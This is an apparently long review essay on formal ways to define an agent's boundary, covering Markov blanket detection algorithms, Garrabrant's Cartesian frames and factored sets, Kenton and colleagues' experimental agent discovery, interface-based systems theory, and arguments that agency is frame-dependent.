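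Allowing for leaks is essential, because an agent with a perfect blanket could not learn or communicate, but it is hard to decide how much leakage to allow. Zarncke allowed as little as was practical, so the program merged agents that weren't independent because they shared resources. It merged the solar panels for a different reason. Panels that always do the same thing share as much information as possible, so the program groups them at the start, and the blanket test never separates them, even if it allows more leakage. The program also misclassified variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke had to redesign the simulated agents to avoid rare states.

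The program doesn't yet follow anything that moves. Zarncke acknowledges that a fixed set of raw measurements can't be the blanket of a moving agent, and suggests looking for quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, perhaps with slot attention, a machine-learning technique for representing a scene as separate objects. Other problems would come up outside a simulation. The computation grows very quickly with the number of variables, an unmeasured common cause can make two agents look like one, and an agent may change while the program is still collecting data. Zarncke says the method doesn't discover agents in real-world data.

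Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that allows for movement. It labels each small element of a system, such as a particle or a point on a fuse, as inside, boundary or environment, and these labels can change over time. An element can't switch directly from inside to environment, so a molecule leaving a cell has to count as part of the boundary first. Three sets of summary variables describe the inside, the boundary and the environment as wholes, and the inside and environment may influence each other only through the boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summary variables. In effect, it learns from data where the agent is, which Wentworth's "whichever cell holds the agent" takes as given.

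The algorithm also uses a different kind of independence from the one in Parr's beads. In the long-run distribution of Parr's system, the outer beads are independent given the middle bead's position at a single moment. Beck and Ramstead note that most systems whose inside and outside interact only through a boundary don't have this property. Their inside and outside are instead independent given the boundary's whole history, so the algorithm uses that.

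Even so, there are far too many blankets, because every element has one at every moment and allowing blankets to move adds vastly more. Beck and Ramstead choose among them by parsimony, preferring the labels that give the simplest good description of the whole system. They say that this principle comes from outside Friston's theory and that the resulting objects have no special metaphysical status. They largely concede Bruineberg and colleagues' point, although parsimony is a much better extra assumption than deciding beforehand that eight particles are inside.

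They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems, running it at least ten times on each and keeping the run with the best score:

| System | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on momentum | Most often, the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with balls becoming boundary briefly as they collide. The next most common answer made the still balls the boundary between left and right. |
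| A burning fuse | The flame as the object, with a boundary at its front and back. The object disappears when the flame goes out. |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that loops chaotically around two centres | The point as "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. |
| Particle Lenia, in which drifting particles form something like a cell | Five objects: the early disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. |

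The fuse is the best evidence that a blanket can follow something that moves and changes its material. The flame's speed varied with the supply of fuel and oxygen, so nobody could have drawn its path in advance, but the labels still followed it. An older method that uses fixed blankets did much worse on the cradle, where it always picked an object centred on the middle ball. Beck and Ramstead conclude that their results settle the dispute over whether blankets can describe flames and organisms. That conclusion is fair for flames, at least in simulation. The results don't answer Nave's deeper objection, because the algorithm labels the flame without representing how burning keeps it going.

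The other tests are less encouraging for finding agents. In the Lorenz example, the "object" is just a phase in the movement of a single point. In the Lenia example, the algorithm gave the membrane a new label when it grew rotating arms, and the nucleus a new label when it tightened. Because the algorithm sorts things by how they behave, it may treat an agent that changes its behaviour as a new object. A person shouldn't lose their boundary by learning or falling ill. In some runs on the fuse, the algorithm put the object in the burned part behind the flame, although these runs scored worse. It also assumes linear dynamics, and Beck and Ramstead warn that it can't be relied on for prediction.

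*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, April 2026) makes the role of extra assumptions explicit. It adapts the algorithm to product design by adding requirements for what an object should do and a penalty for missing them. Its main example is a simulated cup, whose blanket is its surface. When the data are weak, the requirements largely determine which boundary the algorithm chooses, and when the data contain no information, they determine it completely. This may suit a designer but not someone hoping to discover a person's boundary objectively, since two observers with different purposes could get different answers from the same poor data.

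*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses Markov blankets to detect when the causal relationships in a stream of data switch from one pattern to another. The method worked on synthetic data and on records from computer systems, but it identifies periods of time rather than agents, and the tests covered only linear relationships and two or three patterns. At the moment of a switch, information about the blanket is lost and the method has trouble deciding which pattern a measurement belongs to. Any program that follows an agent through a sudden change would face the same problem.

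## What do Cartesian frames and other rival formalisms do differently?

A search for Markov blankets starts with variables, whereas Garrabrant's Cartesian frames start with an agent's choices. Garrabrant proposed the frames in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), partly because most models of agency assume one fixed way of dividing up the world, with no way to switch to another.

### An agent as a set of options

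A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment might be in, and · is a function that takes one of each and gives the world that results. In Garrabrant's simplest example the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or doesn't, which makes four worlds:

| | Rain | Sun |
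|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent picks the row and the environment picks the column. An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. If it can do both, it controls the fact. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains.

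The same table also shows what the agent can perceive. If the agent can look out of the window before deciding, it has two more options, carrying the umbrella only if it rains and carrying it only if the sun shines, so the table has two more rows. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that copies one of them where the fact is true and the other where it is false. A frame therefore separates action from perception without a list of limbs and sense organs. An agent can't both observe and control the same fact, because if it could do both with whether it carries its umbrella, it could choose to carry it exactly when it wasn't carrying it, which is impossible.

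The definition of control is strict. If a meteor might destroy the Earth before the agent is born, the table gains a column in which every row leads to the same world, and the agent no longer controls anything, not even the umbrella. Garrabrant defines an operation that deletes this column, so we can say what the agent controls assuming no meteor strikes.

Nothing in the table marks the rows as belonging to the agent. If we swap the rows and columns, we get an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent and the person is its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) also shows how to move only some of the choices across the boundary between agent and environment. For example, if a team has two players with two options each, and there are two possible kinds of weather, the team's frame has four rows and two columns. The frame for one player has two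 rows and four columns, because the teammate's choice now belongs to the environment. Both frames contain the same eight worlds.

The player is a subagent of the team. A driver who has promised not to take the country road is a subagent in another sense, facing the same environment with fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues compare frames using morphisms, which are pairs of functions, g and h. The function g takes each option a in the first frame to an option in the second, and h takes each environment f in the second frame to one in the first. The resulting worlds must agree, so a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, where ⋆ is the second frame's own function. For the driver, g maps each road to itself and h maps each kind of weather to itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can reach any subagent by giving up some options and then handing part of the remaining choice to the environment.

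Cartesian frames can represent agents inside agents, such as a clerk in a sales department in a company, because the formalism allows every split between agent and environment.

### Grouping objects and splitting states

In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), partly a response to Critch, Garrabrant distinguishes two ways of picking out an agent. If the world consists of objects, such as atoms, we can partition them into those inside the agent and those outside. We can also factor the set of possible world states, writing each state as a pair of coordinates, one for the agent and one for the environment. Every partition of the objects gives a factorization of the states, but many factorizations don't come from any partition.

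Two cells, x and y, are enough to show this. Each holds 0 or 1, so the world has four states. The only way to put one cell inside and one outside gives the coordinates x and y. But we could also keep x and replace y with x XOR y, which is 0 when the cells match and 1 when they differ:

| x | y | x XOR y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every combination of x and x XOR y occurs exactly once, so the two values are valid coordinates, although x XOR y isn't the state of any group of cells.

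The choice of coordinates changes what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose the agent sets x. If the environment's coordinate is y, flipping x leaves y alone and changes whether the cells match. If the environment's coordinate is x XOR y, flipping x also flips y, so whether the cells match stays the same. The second choice would be strange for two lamps, but it is easier to defend if x is what a person does today and y is a prediction of it that someone wrote down yesterday. If the predictor is right nine times in ten whatever the person does, then arguably the accuracy of the prediction stays fixed, and the prediction would have been different if the person had acted differently. Decision theorists have argued about cases like this for decades. Garrabrant holds that these counterfactuals come from dividing the world into agent and environment.

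We can sometimes use statistics to choose between the two splits. If x is a fair coin and y is independently 1 nine times in ten, x carries no information about y but 0.53 bits about whether they match, which favours the cells. In the prediction example, x carries 0.53 bits about y and none about whether they match, which favours XOR. If x and y are independent fair coins, both splits have independent coordinates, so the statistics favour neither. A Cartesian frame contains no probabilities, so we can never use it to make this choice. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work.

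Garrabrant prefers factorizations mainly because the world doesn't come already divided into objects. We can define the United States and Canada in terms of atoms, but not a gene, a meme or an algorithm. An algorithm can run on many computers at once and remains the same algorithm when it moves to new ones. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He also argues that starting from a list of objects assumes half the problem is already solved, though he admits that this argument is weaker than it sounds.

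So far these boundaries are thin: everything is either inside or outside, with nothing in between. Garrabrant thinks Critch is right to want thick ones, which he describes as the overlap of the inside and the outside. For example, in a row of three cells that each hold 0 or 1, the inside could be the left and middle cells and the outside the middle and right cells, which makes the middle cell the boundary. The inside and the outside have four states each, but only eight of the sixteen pairs give the middle cell the same value. Once we fix that value, any value of the left cell is possible with any value of the right cell, which is the Markov blanket condition with possibility in place of probability.

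Critch's own definition already uses a factorization, since its four parts serve as coordinates for the world state. In the comments, Critch objected mainly to the terms. He wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which are hard to express as groups of particles, and noted that Garrabrant was using four words (partition, boundary, factorization and frame) for two things. He proposed "boundary part" for a piece of a partition and "boundary factor" for a coordinate. Garrabrant agreed completely, but declined to rename Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations" because the benefit seemed small.

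### Does time come first?

Critch and Garrabrant disagree about time. Critch's formulas compare the state of the whole world at one time step with its state at the next. Garrabrant would rather derive time from something more basic, as he does in his later theory of finite factored sets. The theory starts with a set of states and one way of factoring it into coordinates. A variable's history is the smallest set of coordinates that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal (roughly, independent) if their histories share no coordinates, and one comes before the other if its history is part of the other's.

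In the two-cell world with coordinates x and y, the history of x is just x, and the history of x XOR y is both coordinates, so x comes before x XOR y. If the coordinates are instead x and x XOR y, then y depends on both, so x comes before y. In the prediction example, this puts today's action before yesterday's prediction. Garrabrant accepts such results, but they make the order depend on choosing the right factorization. He had hoped to discover one true factorization underlying all the others, but by 2022 he no longer thought it would be that simple. He also conceded that finite factored sets cannot express the direction of an entanglement, which is a serious gap for anyone who needs to tell actions from perceptions.

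davidad's alternative to the clock is a partial order of causes, and two computers that exchange messages show why it helps. Each has its own sequence of events, and sending a message comes before receiving it, but there may be no fact about which of two other events came first. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says that Garrabrant's approach is better still, and that he wouldn't be shocked if it turned out to be necessary, but that it makes boundaries even harder to define. Garrabrant himself says his view isn't very workable as advice, and that anyone who can say something interesting about boundaries using a simple notion of time should go ahead.

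A partial order seems sufficient for cells and computer networks, but less clearly so for people whose behaviour an AI can predict in detail, because a copy of a person's decision may then exist before the person makes it.

### What a frame takes for granted

A frame specifies an agent's options and assumes the agent can freely choose among them, which can be an advantage. In the same dialogue, davidad suggests using boundaries to pick out the humans in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI models them so well that it would otherwise treat them as part of the environment. A frame would suit the second step because it represents a person's options however predictable the person is.

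Cartesian frames don't help with the first step. We can write down a frame for a stone with the options "roll left" and "roll right", even if the stone can't do either by itself. As a commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out, frames are a language for thinking about agents in general, while Critch wants a condition for telling when a system contains one. A gas in thermal equilibrium should fail that condition, even though frames should be able to describe it.

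According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski told Lakin that he knew of no framework that could define an agent's boundary adequately, including Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. He saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist, and said he would like a definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. Demski later withdrew his argument against blankets, but that argument was about movement and doesn't apply to frames. He still seems right about frames, because they assume the split between agent and environment that we want to find.

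### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) do try to find agents, using experiments. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. This definition excludes the stone that passes Critch's definition.

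Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going right works only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will switch to going left. The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice have no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse now stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it must have been adapting for the sake of the consequences, so its choice counts as a decision. A similar test shows that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake but cares where it ends up only as a way to get the cheese.

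A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if we connected it to a device that cools the room instead of heating it. But its designers would have built it differently for such a device, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer adapt after training. Garrabrant similarly suggests that an agent's boundary might include the history of its development.

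Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions, but one of these rules out cases where a human and a robot share a goal. In those cases, the algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent, much as Zarncke's program merged agents that shared resources.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a decision is missing from the model, the algorithm labels its effects as decisions. In one reinforcement learning design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The full model of this design contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method for needing extra variables that describe how the ordinary ones respond to their causes. The method finds an agent in the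 mouse example with these variables but not in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is that needs only the ordinary variables.

Even when the method works, it labels only choices and goals, so it can show that the mouse makes decisions but not where the mouse's boundary is. It is therefore a better supplement to Markov blankets than a replacement, because it could reject candidates that have a tight boundary but don't act for reasons.

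### Starting from interfaces

The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop of April 2024 drew researchers in artificial life and many category theorists, who study how structures fit together. Nathaniel Virgo's talk on control theory set the direction for the rest of the meeting. According to the Topos Institute's write-up, a small group went through the talk's words and symbols one by one and found that people had understood basic terms differently. Virgo had meant ordinary sets and functions, while one listener was thinking of fibrations and another of polynomial functors, both more abstract ways to describe systems that depend on one another.

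The group proposed to settle this with a theory developed by David Jaz Myers. In this theory, every system has an interface, which specifies what the system exposes to others. An interaction is a way of wiring several interfaces into a new one, which joins their systems into a larger system. For example, a thermostat takes in a temperature and puts out a switch setting, while a room takes in heat and puts out a temperature. Wired together, they make a heated room, whose interface might be only the weather outside and the electricity supply.

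This handles nesting neatly, because a system built from smaller ones gets an interface of its own. But someone has to specify the first interfaces. The group also left several terms undefined, including "time" and "part of the system". A theory of boundaries most needs a definition of the second, since finding a cell in a soup of particles means going from the whole to a part. Another group at the workshop tried to define things by the wholes they belong to, and one organiser concluded that "boundary" had been used for two ideas, the edge of an agent's body and the range of conditions in which it can survive. *Nondeterministic behaviours in double categorical systems theory* (Wang, 2025) has since extended Myers's theory to systems whose next state isn't determined, including some with imprecise probabilities. This brings the theory closer to the noisy systems Critch had in mind, but the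 interfaces must still be specified first.

### Who draws the line?

In later work, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any agent that keeps things within acceptable limits as having beliefs about its environment. This includes a doorstop, although its beliefs never change. The proof also starts with an agent, an environment and an interface already given. Virgo and colleagues list where to draw the boundary among the choices that the observer has to make.

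They suggest that we might remove the observer by studying every possible division of a system into agent and environment, or by scoring divisions against one another. Studying every division would be a very large job. Three cells that each hold 0 or 1 can be divided in only three ways if we put one cell inside and two outside, but in 840 ways if we allow any factorization of the eight states into a two-valued coordinate and a four-valued one. So we seem to need some kind of score, and one candidate is Beck and Ramstead's preference for the simplest good description.

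Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any boundary is the correct one. They argue that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two. Abel and colleagues treat a Markov blanket as one way to write down a boundary that someone has chosen.

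Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument supports the claim that there are many possible frames better than the claim that the choice among them is "arbitrary". The stick example supports two reasonable boundaries, at the hand and at the tip, but not one around the left arm and half a table. They also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to choose a frame.

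Having even two reasonable boundaries to choose from can be a problem for davidad's purposes. Breaking a blind person's cane is an injury if the person's boundary includes the cane, and property damage if it doesn't. A commenter on davidad's dialogue suggested that people might have to choose some boundaries by preference, such as those of property or a municipality, and that builders of AI systems could then use the boundaries that the law already protects. The commenter guessed that preserving life may not require such choices, but could easily think of corner cases, such as when a fetus gets a boundary of its own.
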